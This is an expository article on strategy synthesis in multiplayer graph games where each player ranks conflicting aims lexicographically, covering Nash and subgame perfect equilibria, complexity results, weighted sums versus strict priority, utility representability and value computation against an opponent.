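# Strategy synthesis in multiplayer games where each player has ranked, conflicting aims

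## Games, strategies and equilibria: the background

Strategy synthesis is the automatic computation of a strategy. Given a model of an interaction and a statement of what the participants want, a program works out how one or all of them should act. The field draws on game theory and on formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Its classical setting has two players with opposite interests, a controller and a hostile environment. Many interactions instead involve several parties whose interests only partly conflict, and each party has more than one aim, in a strict order of importance. An ambulance driver, for example, wants first to avoid a crash, then to arrive, then to keep to the speed limit. An aim's place in this ranking is its priority level, and level 1 is the most important. A player compares two outcomes at level 1 and uses level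 2 only to break a tie. This is called the lexicographic order, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by their first letter and then by their second.

### Games on graphs

The usual model of a game is a finite directed graph. Each vertex stands for a situation and belongs to one player, and each edge is a possible move. Bruyère (2017), in *Computer aided synthesis*, describes play as moving an imaginary pebble around the graph. The owner of the vertex under the pebble picks an outgoing edge, the pebble moves along it, then the owner of the next vertex picks, and so on forever. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so there is always a next move. The model can still represent an interaction that ends, such as crossing a junction, by giving each final vertex a single edge that leads back to itself.

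A play is the infinite path of the pebble, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. Each player has a preference relation, which determines whether the player prefers one outcome to another. Bruyère assumes that players can compare any two different outcomes, but real players sometimes cannot, so a preference relation may leave some pairs unranked.

A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's next move after every history that ends in one of that player's vertices. Since there are infinitely many histories, it matters how much of the past a strategy depends on. A positional strategy depends only on the current vertex. A finite-memory strategy also depends on the state of a finite machine that keeps track of the history. For example, a guard in a hall between two rooms may have to check both rooms repeatedly. A positional strategy fails because it sends the guard through the same door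 every time. One bit of memory, recording the last door used, is enough. Tossing a coin at each return to the hall also works, with probability 1, and Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, use randomisation in this way, as a substitute for memory. The difference matters to engineers because they can build a finite-memory strategy as a controller, and the strategy's memory is part of the controller's size.

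In a turn-based game, one player moves at a time and knows the whole history. In a concurrent game, all players choose an action at the same moment, and the combination of their actions determines the next vertex, or the probabilities of the possible next vertices. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the second player can always win if the players take turns, but no fixed choice is safe if they move simultaneously. In a continuous game, the state is a list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of a vertex. The players choose control inputs, such as steering and braking, and the play is the resulting trajectory.

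### Conditions on infinite plays

An aim can be a condition that a play meets or fails, or a cost that the player wants to keep low. Five kinds of aim recur in the literature.

A reachability condition holds if the play visits a target set at least once, as when an ambulance gets to the hospital. A safety condition holds if the play never visits a set of bad vertices, such as those where the ambulance crashes. The negation of a reachability condition is a safety condition, and vice versa, so an opponent who wants to stop a player from reaching a target has a safety aim. A Büchi condition, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, holds if the play visits some set infinitely often. For example, the ambulance must keep returning to its station, however long each round takes. A finite history can't show whether a Büchi condition holds, because the visits could always stop later or start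 again.

Parity conditions combine several demands of this kind. Every vertex has a whole number, its colour, and a play meets the condition if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. For a traffic light at a side road, colour 1 could mark a car arriving there, colour 2 a green light for the side road, colour 3 a fault in which both roads have green, and colour 0 everything else. The condition then holds if faults eventually stop and, if cars keep arriving, green lights keep coming too. A designer who wants no faults at all has to add a safety condition. A Büchi condition is the special case with colour 2 on the target set and colour 1 elsewhere, and adding 1 to every colour turns a parity condition into its negation. Much of the literature calls the colours "priorities", but Bruyère's term avoids confusion with the ranking of a player's aims, which is unrelated.

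A parity automaton is a finite machine that applies the same test to any infinite sequence. It reads the sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it based on the colours of the states it visits infinitely often. Parity automata can express everything expressible in linear temporal logic, the common notation for requirements such as "after every request there is eventually a green light".

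The fifth kind is quantitative. Every edge has a weight, and the mean payoff of a play is the long-run average weight per move. A van that settles into burning three litres on every trip out and one litre on every trip back averages two litres per leg, regardless of what it burned earlier. The averages over longer and longer histories may not converge, so one version of the definition uses their upper limit and the other their lower limit. The two versions agree on a play that ends in a repeating cycle, where both equal the cycle's average weight.

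### Synthesis and verification

Synthesis takes a game and an aim and returns a strategy that achieves the aim, or reports that none exists. Bruyère's example is an autopilot that controls a plane's speed but not the weather. Synthesis treats the weather as an opponent and looks for a strategy that achieves the aim whatever the opponent does. The threshold problem is to decide whether a player can guarantee an outcome at least as good as a given one. For all the conditions above, Martin's theorem implies that in a turn-based game between two opponents, either the player has a strategy that enforces the condition or the opponent has one that prevents it. A designer whose specification is unachievable can therefore study the opponent's strategy to see what goes wrong.

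Verification checks whether a model of a finished system satisfies a given property. If it does not, most tools return a play that violates the property.

Treating all other players as opponents is often too pessimistic. Alluwaym and colleagues note that it rules out cooperation between components whose aims are compatible. The alternative is to assume that the others pursue their own aims and to look for stable joint behaviour.

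### Three equilibria at one junction

A car reaches a junction just ahead of an ambulance. The car moves first, and either yields or blocks the way. If it blocks, the ambulance either stops or rams it. Each driver aims to avoid a crash (level 1) and delay (level 2).

| Course of events | Ambulance (crash, delay) | Car (crash, delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Car blocks, ambulance stops | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
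| Car blocks, ambulance rams | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Let σ be this choice of strategies, and let σ₋ᵢ be the strategies of everyone except player i. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if no player i has another strategy σ′ᵢ such that i prefers the play that (σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) produces to the play that σ produces. Bruyère compares it to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others keep it.

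Suppose the ambulance driver's strategy is to ram if blocked, and the car driver's is to yield. Yielding delays the car driver by five units of time, but blocking would cause a crash, which is worse than any delay. The ambulance driver already has the best possible outcome. So this is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on a threat that the ambulance driver has no reason to carry out. Once the car has blocked the way, stopping gives the ambulance driver (0, 10) and ramming gives (1, 0), which is worse because the driver's first aim is to avoid a crash.

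Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that the play never reaches. Here one can find it by working backwards from the last decision. A blocked ambulance stops. The car driver foresees this, compares (0, 5) for yielding with (0, 0) for blocking, and blocks. Two of the four strategy pairs are Nash equilibria, but the one that lets the ambulance through is not subgame perfect, so "block and stop" is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

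The result depends on how the players rank their aims. If the ambulance driver put delay at level 1 and crashes at level 2, ramming would be the better reply to a blocked road. The threat to ram would then be credible and the car driver would yield, so the player with the more reckless ranking gets the better outcome.

Both definitions assume that the moves open to a player do not depend on what the others do. That is often wrong for vehicles, which cannot occupy the same space. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in a game where one player's available moves depend on what the others do. Suppose both drivers at the junction choose at the same moment whether to go or wait, and the model forbids both from going. Ramming is then impossible, and a driver who waits is delayed as much as before. "Ambulance goes, car waits" is a generalised equilibrium, since the car driver would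 like to go but the ambulance's choice rules that out. "Car goes, ambulance waits" is one for the same reason. If both wait, either would gain by going, so that is not an equilibrium. A modeller can therefore treat a crash as a cost at level 1 or forbid it. The choice matters when no safe move is left, because a player can still minimise the damage if a crash is a cost but has no permitted move if crashes are forbidden.

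A game can have several equilibria, so a question about them must specify whether it concerns some or all of them. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies the constrained existence problem, the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a stated interval. Rational verification means checking whether a property holds in some or in all equilibria. At the turn-based junction, "nobody crashes" holds in both Nash equilibria, while "the ambulance is not delayed" holds in one of them and in no subgame perfect equilibrium. Rational synthesis means computing a strategy for one system, assuming that the other players respond with an equilibrium among themselves.

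### What the complexity classes mean for someone running a solver

Complexity classes group problems by how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with input size. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. For example, if the time grows with the cube of the input size, a graph twice as large takes eight times as long, which is usually manageable. Deciding which player wins a two-player game with a reachability, safety or Büchi condition is in P.

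NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check, though perhaps slow to find. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A program can check a given list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs.

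No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly on every input, but a solver may still be fast on a particular one. Fortnow notes that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work perfectly well on the cases people care about. Complexity theorists used to assume, under the exponential time hypothesis, that NP-complete problems take fully exponential time, but OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds that older papers derive from the hypothesis have lost their support. Running times in practice have not changed. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters of the algorithm behind the refutation that it is still an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

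PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time. Game problems are often in this class because checking "I have a move such that for every reply I have a move" nests one search inside another. The answer may have no short proof, so a user may have to trust the solver or check an enormous strategy. The constrained existence problem for subgame perfect equilibria with reachability aims is PSPACE-complete, according to Alluwaym and colleagues. The same problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete.

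Every algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs exponential time on some inputs. At 2EXPTIME, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so an input of size 5 may take 2³², or about four billion, steps, and an input of size 10 may take a number of steps with more than 300 digits. Synthesis from linear temporal logic is the standard example. These running times are less prohibitive than they look when the exponent depends on something small. A specification may be ten symbols long while the graph has a million vertices, and a method that is exponential only in the number of players can be usable with three players.

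A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives a correct answer on every input. Brice proves that the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria is undecidable in energy games, where each player has a reserve that must not run out. A procedure exists that eventually finds a suitable equilibrium if there is one. If there is none, the procedure may run forever, so a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether a suitable equilibrium exists.

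Many methods for richer games solve parity games with two opposed players as an intermediate step. For decades the complexity of these parity games was unclear. Solving them is in both NP and co-NP, which suggested that it was not among the hardest problems in NP, but nobody had a polynomial algorithm. In 2017 Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a quasi-polynomial one, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity (2024). Its running time is the input size raised to an exponent that grows very slowly. By October 2026 the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also included quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games.

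A month later Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are turn-based games where chance makes some of the moves. The result also covers parity games. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, convert any parity game with chance moves into a reachability game with chance moves in polynomial time, and an ordinary parity game is the special case where chance never moves. Parity games are therefore in P. Any method that solves parity games of polynomial size and otherwise takes polynomial time thus also runs in polynomial time overall, even where papers from before late 2026 give a weaker bound.

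## Ranked aims compared with weights, thresholds and trade-off curves

The drivers at the junction compared outcomes by crashes first and used delay only to break a tie. The same comparison works with any number of levels. Suppose each outcome gives a player a list of costs, starting with level 1. In the lexicographic order, a list a is better than a list b if aₖ < bₖ at the first level k where they differ. Later levels make no difference. So (0, 10, 3) is better than (1, 0, 0), because it is lower at level 1, but worse than (0, 9, 50), because the two tie at level 1 and it is higher at level 2. Bruyère gives the same definition for payoffs, but with the inequality reversed because players want payoffs to be high.

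One of any two different lists is always better than the other. The order is also transitive. If a is better than b and they first differ at level k, and b is better than c and they first differ at level m, then a is better than c and they first differ at the smaller of k and m.

### Nested minimisation

The set X of options is often infinite, so a solver can't compare every pair, but it can find the best options one level at a time. It first minimises the level 1 cost over X and keeps the set X₁ of all minimisers. It then minimises the level 2 cost over X₁ to get X₂, and so on. The options left after the last level are exactly the lexicographically best ones. This method needs a minimum to exist at every step, which is guaranteed if the costs are continuous and X is closed and bounded, because each Xₖ is then closed and bounded too.

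With two levels, the task is to minimise c₂(x) over those x that minimise c₁ over X. *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each player in a continuous game a nested problem of this form. It numbers the levels in reverse, so the innermost and most important problem has the highest number.

The usual implementation solves level 1, records the best value c₁\*, adds the constraint c₁(x) ≤ c₁\*, and moves on to level 2. For linear programmes, where all costs and constraints are linear, a shortcut avoids the extra constraints. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) attributes it to Akgül (1984). After each level, the solver keeps only the variables with zero reduced cost, meaning that increasing them slightly would not worsen the level just solved.

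Solving the levels in sequence is harder in a game. Lee and colleagues point out that each player's costs and available moves depend on the others' decisions, so c₁\* changes whenever another player changes strategy.

### Other rules for conflicting aims

Suppose an ambulance driver can choose from six routes. The costs, in order of importance, are crash risk per million trips, minutes late, and km/h over the speed limit.

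| Route | Crash risk | Minutes late | Km/h over | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14 | 0 | weights 100, 1, 1 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 10 | lexicographic order; weights 100, 1, 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 10 | slack of 1 on risk; weights 3, 1, 0.1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | risk capped at 5 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 0 | counting order; weights 1, 1, 1 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 10 | none of these |

The lexicographic order selects B. Routes A and B tie on risk, and B is less late. The speeding column has no influence.

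A weighted sum multiplies each cost by a weight, adds the results and selects the option with the lowest total. The weights act as exchange rates between costs. With weights 3, 1 and 0.1, one extra crash per million trips is as bad as three minutes of lateness, and C has the lowest total. The result also depends on the units. If the driver measured lateness in seconds and kept the same weights, lateness would count sixty times as much. The lexicographic order doesn't depend on units, because changing them doesn't alter which of two costs is lower.

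A hard constraint rules out every option beyond a fixed limit. If the driver caps risk at 5 and then minimises lateness, the driver takes D. This rule treats all risks under the cap as equal, so the driver accepts three more crashes per million trips than on C to save one minute. If the cap were 0.5, no route would qualify.

The epsilon-constraint method minimises one cost while keeping the others within chosen bounds. A bound can be a fixed cap, as for D, or the best achievable value plus a permitted margin, called the slack. The lowest risk is 1, so a slack of 1 allows A, B and C, and C is the least late of these. Unlike a fixed cap, slack always leaves at least one option.

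One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. Here, C dominates F. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates, in this case A to E. With two costs, it can be drawn as a trade-off curve. The frontier doesn't settle which option to choose, because dominance doesn't rank every pair. For example, A is safer than E but slower. Some players have only a partial order like this, and their games need separate methods.

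The lexicographic choice is always on the frontier, since any option that dominated it would also be lexicographically better. A weighted sum with positive weights also selects from the frontier, but it can't reach every point there. For example, no positive weights select D. An average of C and E with shares 4/7 and 3/7 has costs of about (5, 3.4, 5.7), which is as good as D on risk and better on the other two. D's weighted total is therefore higher than the average of the totals for C and E, so at least one of those routes has a lower total than D. A cap on risk can select points like D, which is one reason to prefer caps when the frontier is not convex.

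The counting order ranks options by how many aims they meet, regardless of the aims' importance. If an aim is met when its cost is zero, E meets two aims, A meets one and the others meet none. So E, the most dangerous route, ranks first. The counting order suits a player with several aims of equal importance.

Lee and colleagues contrast ranked aims with weighted sums, epsilon-constraints and goal programming, which minimises the distance from chosen targets. With these methods, improving one aim may worsen another, and the methods themselves do not make any aim more important than the others.

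### When weights can imitate a strict ranking

In the table, the weights 100, 1 and 0.1 gave the same choice as the lexicographic order. If all costs are whole numbers from 0 to M, there are weights that reproduce the entire order. A list of d such costs can be read as a number with d digits in base M + 1:

c₁(M+1)^(d−1) + c₂(M+1)^(d−2) + … + c_d.

Suppose two lists first differ at level k. The digit at level k contributes a difference of at least (M+1)^(d−k). The later digits together can offset at most (M+1)^(d−k) − 1, so they cannot reverse the comparison. In the table, M is 14 and the base is 15. Route B becomes 1 × 225 + 12 × 15 + 10 = 415, A becomes 435, and C becomes 550, which matches their ranking.

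Weights large enough to preserve the ranking grow quickly with the number of levels. With costs from 0 to 999, six levels produce totals of up to 18 digits, but the standard 64-bit floating-point format represents whole numbers exactly only up to about 16 digits. Rounding may then erase a difference at the lowest level.

Smaller weights sometimes suffice. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) uses powers of 2, the smallest possible whole-number base, and obtains lexicographically optimal schedules for all the test instances solved within the time limit. Such weights can still fail on other problems. With weights 4, 2 and 1, the routes above have totals of 32, 38, 30, 40, 36 and 48, so C is chosen instead of B. Calculating the weight from bounds on the costs is safer. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem*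 (2026) does this for a planner that first maximises the amount of work completed and then minimises travel costs. It computes a weight for completed work and adds 1 to keep the priority strict.

For two levels, a simple test shows whether any finite weight on level 1 is enough. Let c₁\* be the lowest level 1 cost, and let c₂\* be the lowest level 2 cost among the options that achieve c₁\*. Any option x with a higher level 1 cost reduces the level 2 cost by c₂\* − c₂(x) and raises the level 1 cost by c₁(x) − c₁\*. Let R be the least upper bound, over all such x, of the reduction divided by the increase. If level 2 has weight 1 and level 1 has a weight above R, no reduction at level 2 makes up for the increase at level 1, so the weighted sum gives the lexicographic choice. If the weight on level 1 is below R, some option has a lower weighted sum than that choice. When there are finitely many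 options, R is finite, so a large enough weight exists.

With infinitely many options, R can be infinite. Consider a delivery driver who ranks obeying the speed limit above arriving on time. Let x, between 0 and 1, be the amount of speeding, and suppose the van is 40 − 35x minutes late. The lexicographic choice is x = 0. With weight w on speeding, the driver minimises

wx + 40 − 35x = 40 + (w − 35)x.

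Any weight above 35 gives x = 0, and any weight below 35 gives x = 1. At exactly 35, all amounts of speeding are equally good. Here R is 35, because speeding saves time at a constant rate.

Now suppose lateness is 40 − 35√x, so that the first bit of speeding saves the most time. Setting the derivative of wx + 40 − 35√x to zero gives w = 35/(2√x), so the best amount of speeding is

x = (35/(2w))²

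for any w of at least 17.5. Below that, the formula would exceed 1 and the best choice is x = 1. A weight of 35 gives x = 0.25, and a weight of 350 gives x = 0.0025. No finite weight gives x = 0. The saving per unit of speeding is 35/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, so R is infinite.

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves that with two aims, raising the weight on one never worsens the result for that aim. Given the solutions for two different weights, each is at least as good as the other under its own weight, and adding the two inequalities rules out a worse result for that aim at the higher weight. An engineer can therefore bring speeding as close to zero as necessary, but the weight needed depends on how steep the lateness curve is.

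Linear programmes behave like the straight-line example. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) restates the result that a ranked linear programme with d levels has the same optimal solutions as a weighted sum with weights N^(d−1), N^(d−2), …, 1, for some large enough N. In the earlier results it reviews, the weights depend on the constraint bounds. In a game where other players' moves shift those bounds, a weight that enforces the ranking against one behaviour may be too small against another. Researchers have measured failures of weighted sums in simulated driving games.

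### Why no single number can represent the order

Weighted sums are only one way to combine costs. A utility function is any rule u that gives each outcome a real number such that u(a) > u(b) exactly when a is better than b. With the square-root curve, no weighted sum selects x = 0, yet u = −x ranks every point on the curve correctly, because no two points tie on speeding. If every pair of real numbers is a possible outcome, however, no utility function can represent the ranked aims. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) traces this result to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954.

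Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof. For costs, it begins by supposing that a utility function u represents the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers.

1. For every real number r, the outcome (r, 0) is better than (r, 1). So u(r, 1) < u(r, 0), and there is an interval Iᵣ between these two numbers.
2. If r < s, then (r, 1) is better than (s, 0), because level 1 decides. So u(r, 1) > u(s, 0), and the whole of Iᵣ lies above the whole of Iₛ.
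3. The intervals therefore never overlap. Each contains a rational number, so choosing one from each gives a different rational number for every real number r.
4. This is impossible, because the rational numbers are countable, meaning that one can arrange them in a list, and the real numbers are not.

The proof does not assume that u is continuous or has a particular formula. The obstacle is that each level 1 value needs its own gap on the number line to hold the level 2 comparisons, and the line has room for only countably many non-overlapping gaps.

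The same problem can arise with a single variable. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) orders the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and breaks ties by sign. No number then falls between x and −x for any positive x, so there are again uncountably many gaps. Fishburn proves that a complete and transitive preference has a utility function exactly when some countable set of outcomes is dense in the order. If tied outcomes are counted as one, this means that a member of the set lies between any two outcomes outside it.

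Shi and colleagues find that ranked preferences have a utility function if and only if every level except the last has countably many values and the last level has a utility function of its own. The last level may have any number of values. For a rational-valued first level and a real-valued second level, they list the rational numbers and assign each a gap, keeping the total length of the gaps below 1. They then map the whole real line into each gap with an S-shaped curve.

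Many engineering problems are on the easy side of this boundary. If level 1 records only whether a crash occurs (1 or 0) and level 2 is a lateness of t ≥ 0 minutes, the single cost

crash + t/(1 + t)

reproduces the ranking, because the fraction is always below 1. But this only works for certain outcomes. A sure delay of 9 minutes has cost 0.9. A gamble with a 1% chance of a crash and no delay has an average cost of 0.01. A player who minimises the average therefore takes the gamble, even though avoiding a crash is the first aim.

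### Ranking risky options

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The standard theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, makes four assumptions about how a player compares lotteries:

- Completeness: the player can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
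- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then for some probability α the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is exactly as good as q.

Together, these assumptions hold exactly when the player maximises the expected value of a single utility number. Continuity, also known as an Archimedean condition, fails under a strict ranking. Suppose safety ranks above punctuality, and let p be an on-time arrival, q a safe arrival ten minutes late, and r a crash. Consider a mixture that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. It is worse than q if α is below 1, because it risks a crash, and better than q if α is 1, because it is then simply p. Continuity requires some value of α to make the mixture exactly as good as q, but none does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this pattern into an assumption called Safety First, under which any positive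 probability of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery.

Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity assumption in 1954. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, the other three assumptions hold exactly when the player's utility is a list of numbers and the player compares lotteries lexicographically by their lists of expected values. The theorem doesn't fix the length of the list, and a list of length 1 gives the standard theory. One can rescale each level without changing the player's preferences. One can also add any multiple of the level 1 cost to the level 2 cost, since level 2 matters only when the expected costs at level 1 are equal.

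*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) expresses the same kind of preference with a single number that may be infinite. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers and include a number I greater than every whole number. If more important outcomes have values of I, I², I³ and so on, even the slightest chance of a higher-level outcome outweighs anything below it. A weighted sum can therefore represent a strict ranking if the weights may be infinitely large. Herzberg's examples include military decisions, in which nearly everything is worth risking to win a war, and Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation has infinite value.

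For costs, the rule is to calculate the expected cost at every level and compare the resulting lists. If the level 1 cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a crash. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step planning problem in which some moves have a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome. The best plan gives up a high reward in one state to take the safer route, but follows the higher reward in another state where both routes are equally safe. A planner therefore has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

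Choosing the lottery with the lower expected cost differs from choosing the one more likely to produce the better outcome. Suppose one plan certainly causes one injury, while another causes none with probability 0.9 and twenty with probability 0.1. The second plan has the better outcome nine times out of ten, but its expected number of injuries is 2, so the expected-cost rule selects the first.

Preferring whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome can also produce a cycle. For example, three routes might have equally likely delays of 2, 4 or 9 minutes (A), 1, 6 or 8 minutes (B), and 3, 5 or 7 minutes (C). If the delays are independent, B's is shorter than A's with probability 5/9, A's is shorter than C's with the same probability, and so is C's than B's. All three routes have an expected delay of 5 minutes, so they rank equally by expected delay.

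### Objections to strict priority

Critics object that a tiny gain at level 1 outweighs any loss at level 2. An ambulance driver who ranks avoiding a crash strictly above arriving quickly would accept an hour's delay to reduce the chance of a crash by one in a billion. The driver would not set out at all, since the risk of a crash is lowest in the garage. Almost every action changes that risk slightly, so ties at level 1 are rare and arrival time hardly ever affects the choice.

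One defence of lexicographic rules is that people use them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Yee and others in which about two thirds of the subjects evaluated smartphones lexicographically. This is weak evidence that people would follow such rules in extreme cases, such as accepting an hour's delay for a negligible gain in safety. Many features of a phone have only a few possible values, so ties are common, and little is at stake in the choice.

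A better reply is to allow slack, using level 2 to choose among all options whose level 1 result is close enough to the best. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a planning algorithm by Wray and others (2015) that gives each aim some slack, which its convergence proof assumes. The designer has to choose the slack, but can state it in level 1 units, such as one extra crash per million trips, without deciding how many minutes a crash is worth.

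With slack, however, comparisons may not be transitive. Suppose the driver treats risks that differ by at most 1 as equal, and that routes B and C from the table, with risks of 1 and 2 and delays of 12 and 6 minutes, are joined by a route G with a risk of 3 and a delay of 3 minutes. Then C is better than B and G is better than C, because they are faster, but B is better than G, because it is safer by more than the slack. If all three routes are open, the driver measures slack from the best risk, 1, and takes C. If B closes, the best risk is 2, G becomes admissible, and the driver takes G. Closing a route that the driver was not going to use therefore changes the choice. In games, equilibrium is defined by comparing outcomes in pairs, so a player whose comparisons form a cycle may have no best reply. Slack can also accumulate. A driver who allows an extra risk of 1 at each of ten junctions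 may end up with a total risk 10 above the minimum.

Rounding the level 1 cost avoids the cycles. If the driver rounds risk down to a whole number, risks of 1.0 and 1.9 tie and level 2 decides between them. The comparisons stay transitive, and by the theorem of Shi and colleagues, a utility function exists for certain outcomes if the last level has one. The drawback is that risks of 1.99 and 2.00 fall into different classes, so a difference of 0.01 in risk outweighs any difference in delay.

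A related objection is that many costs in continuous problems have a unique minimum, and when the level 1 cost does, the lower levels have no effect. In the delivery driver example, only x = 0 minimises speeding, so the van is 40 minutes late however strongly lateness depends on speed. Slack helps here too. If the driver may choose any x up to 0.01, lateness falls to 39.65 minutes on the straight line and to 36.5 minutes on the square-root curve.

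The more common remedy is a cost that stays constant once a limit is met. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and level 2 rewards speed. If the level 1 cost is the speed v, the best choice is to stand still. If it is max(0, v − 50), every speed up to 50 has cost zero, and level 2 makes 50 the best choice. This kind of cost also works when the limit cannot be met. Suppose a driver wants a gap of at least 20 metres, but another car has cut in. The level 1 cost is then the shortfall, and the driver reduces it as far as possible before considering comfort.

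Whether weights can reproduce a ranking depends on the exact form of the flat cost. If the cost is max(0, v − 50), a driver who minimises w·max(0, v − 50) − v chooses exactly 50 for any w above 1. Squaring the cost removes the kink at 50, which is awkward for solvers that rely on derivatives, but the best speed then becomes 50 + 1/(2w), which is above the limit for every finite weight. A true ranking gives 50 with either cost.

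With flat costs, the designer still trades safety against time when choosing the limit. A designer who requires a gap of 20 metres instead of 25 accepts some extra risk for a faster journey, and can't tell from the ranking whether that is the right decision.

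## What one player can guarantee against an opponent

A player's result in a game also depends on what the other players do. The cautious approach is to treat them all as a single opponent who may make any move the rules allow. When each aim is a condition that a play meets or misses, an outcome is a list of ones and zeros, such as 101 for a play that meets aims 1 and 3 but misses aim 2. Lists are ranked lexicographically, so 100 beats 011. The player's value at a vertex is the highest list that some strategy guarantees against every strategy of the opponent.

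### Deleting moves that give up value

The obvious method follows the pattern of nested minimisation. It computes the value of aim 1 at every vertex, deletes every move that gives up some of that value, solves the game for aim 2 with the remaining moves, and continues down the ranking.

The method has to delete the opponent's bad moves as well as the player's. *Parameterized complexity of games with monotonically ordered ω-regular objectives* (Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin, 2017) gives a small example. The opponent first moves to v₁ or v₂, and the player can then stay there forever. Aim 1 is to visit v₁ infinitely often, and aim 2 is to visit v₂ infinitely often. The player can guarantee neither aim alone, because the opponent can always pick the other vertex. But the outcome is always 10 (only aim 1 is met) or 01 (only aim 2 is met), so the player can guarantee at least 01. Pruning finds this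 value only if it removes the opponent's move to v₁, which lets the player achieve aim 1. If the opponent makes that move anyway, the player gets 10, which is better than 01.

Even with this correction, the method can fail when there is no opponent. Suppose an ambulance is at a depot s. It can wait there or drive onto a toll bridge u, which leads to the hospital T. Aim 1 is to reach T and aim 2 is to avoid u. The ambulance can reach T from all three places, so aim 1 has value 1 everywhere. If the ambulance waits one turn, it can still cross the bridge later, so neither move at s lowers that value and the method deletes nothing. The method then selects the best way to avoid u, which is to wait at s for ever. That play has outcome 01, while crossing the bridge gives 10.

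Waiting for any single turn does no harm, but waiting for ever fails aim 1. Nested minimisation avoided this problem because it kept a set of complete options. Pruning keeps individual moves, and an infinite play can fail aim 1 even if every move in it is acceptable. This cannot happen if aim 1 is a safety condition, because a play with no unsafe moves is safe. It can happen with reachability and Büchi conditions, which require something to happen but set no deadline.

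One repair, for games without chance, is to test complete lists of results instead of single moves. Another keeps the pruning but forces the play to settle aim 1 before aim 2 has any influence. This second repair also works when some moves are random.

### Ranked conditions without chance

Bruyère and colleagues study the threshold problem for complete lists, under every order in which meeting more aims is never worse, including the lexicographic and counting orders. Their main step turns a threshold into a single condition. For example, suppose there are three aims, ordered lexicographically, and the threshold is 011. The lists at least this good are 011 and every list that starts with 1, so the player succeeds exactly when the play meets aim 1, or meets both aim 2 and aim 3.

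For longer lists, the acceptable combinations are the threshold itself and, for each 0 before its last 1, the list that matches the threshold before that position, has a 1 there, and has only zeros afterwards. The threshold 0010100 gives four combinations: aims 3 and 5, aim 1 alone, aim 2 alone, or aims 3 and 4. With n aims there are never more than n combinations. The player then has to win an ordinary game in which the play must meet at least one of them. In the ambulance example, the player cannot guarantee the threshold 11 but can guarantee 10. Waiting forever meets neither threshold.

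An algorithm can find the value with n such tests, fixing one digit at a time, starting with the most significant. Bruyère and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the opponent first moves to v₁ or v₂. Both lead to v₃, where the player moves to v₄ or v₅. Aim 1 is to visit v₁, aim 2 is to visit v₂ or v₄, and aim 3 is to visit v₅.

1. Can the player guarantee 100? No, because the opponent can move to v₂.
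2. Can the player guarantee 010? Yes, by moving to v₄.
3. Can the player guarantee 011? Yes, by moving to v₅. The outcome is 101 if the opponent chose v₁ and 011 if the opponent chose v₂.

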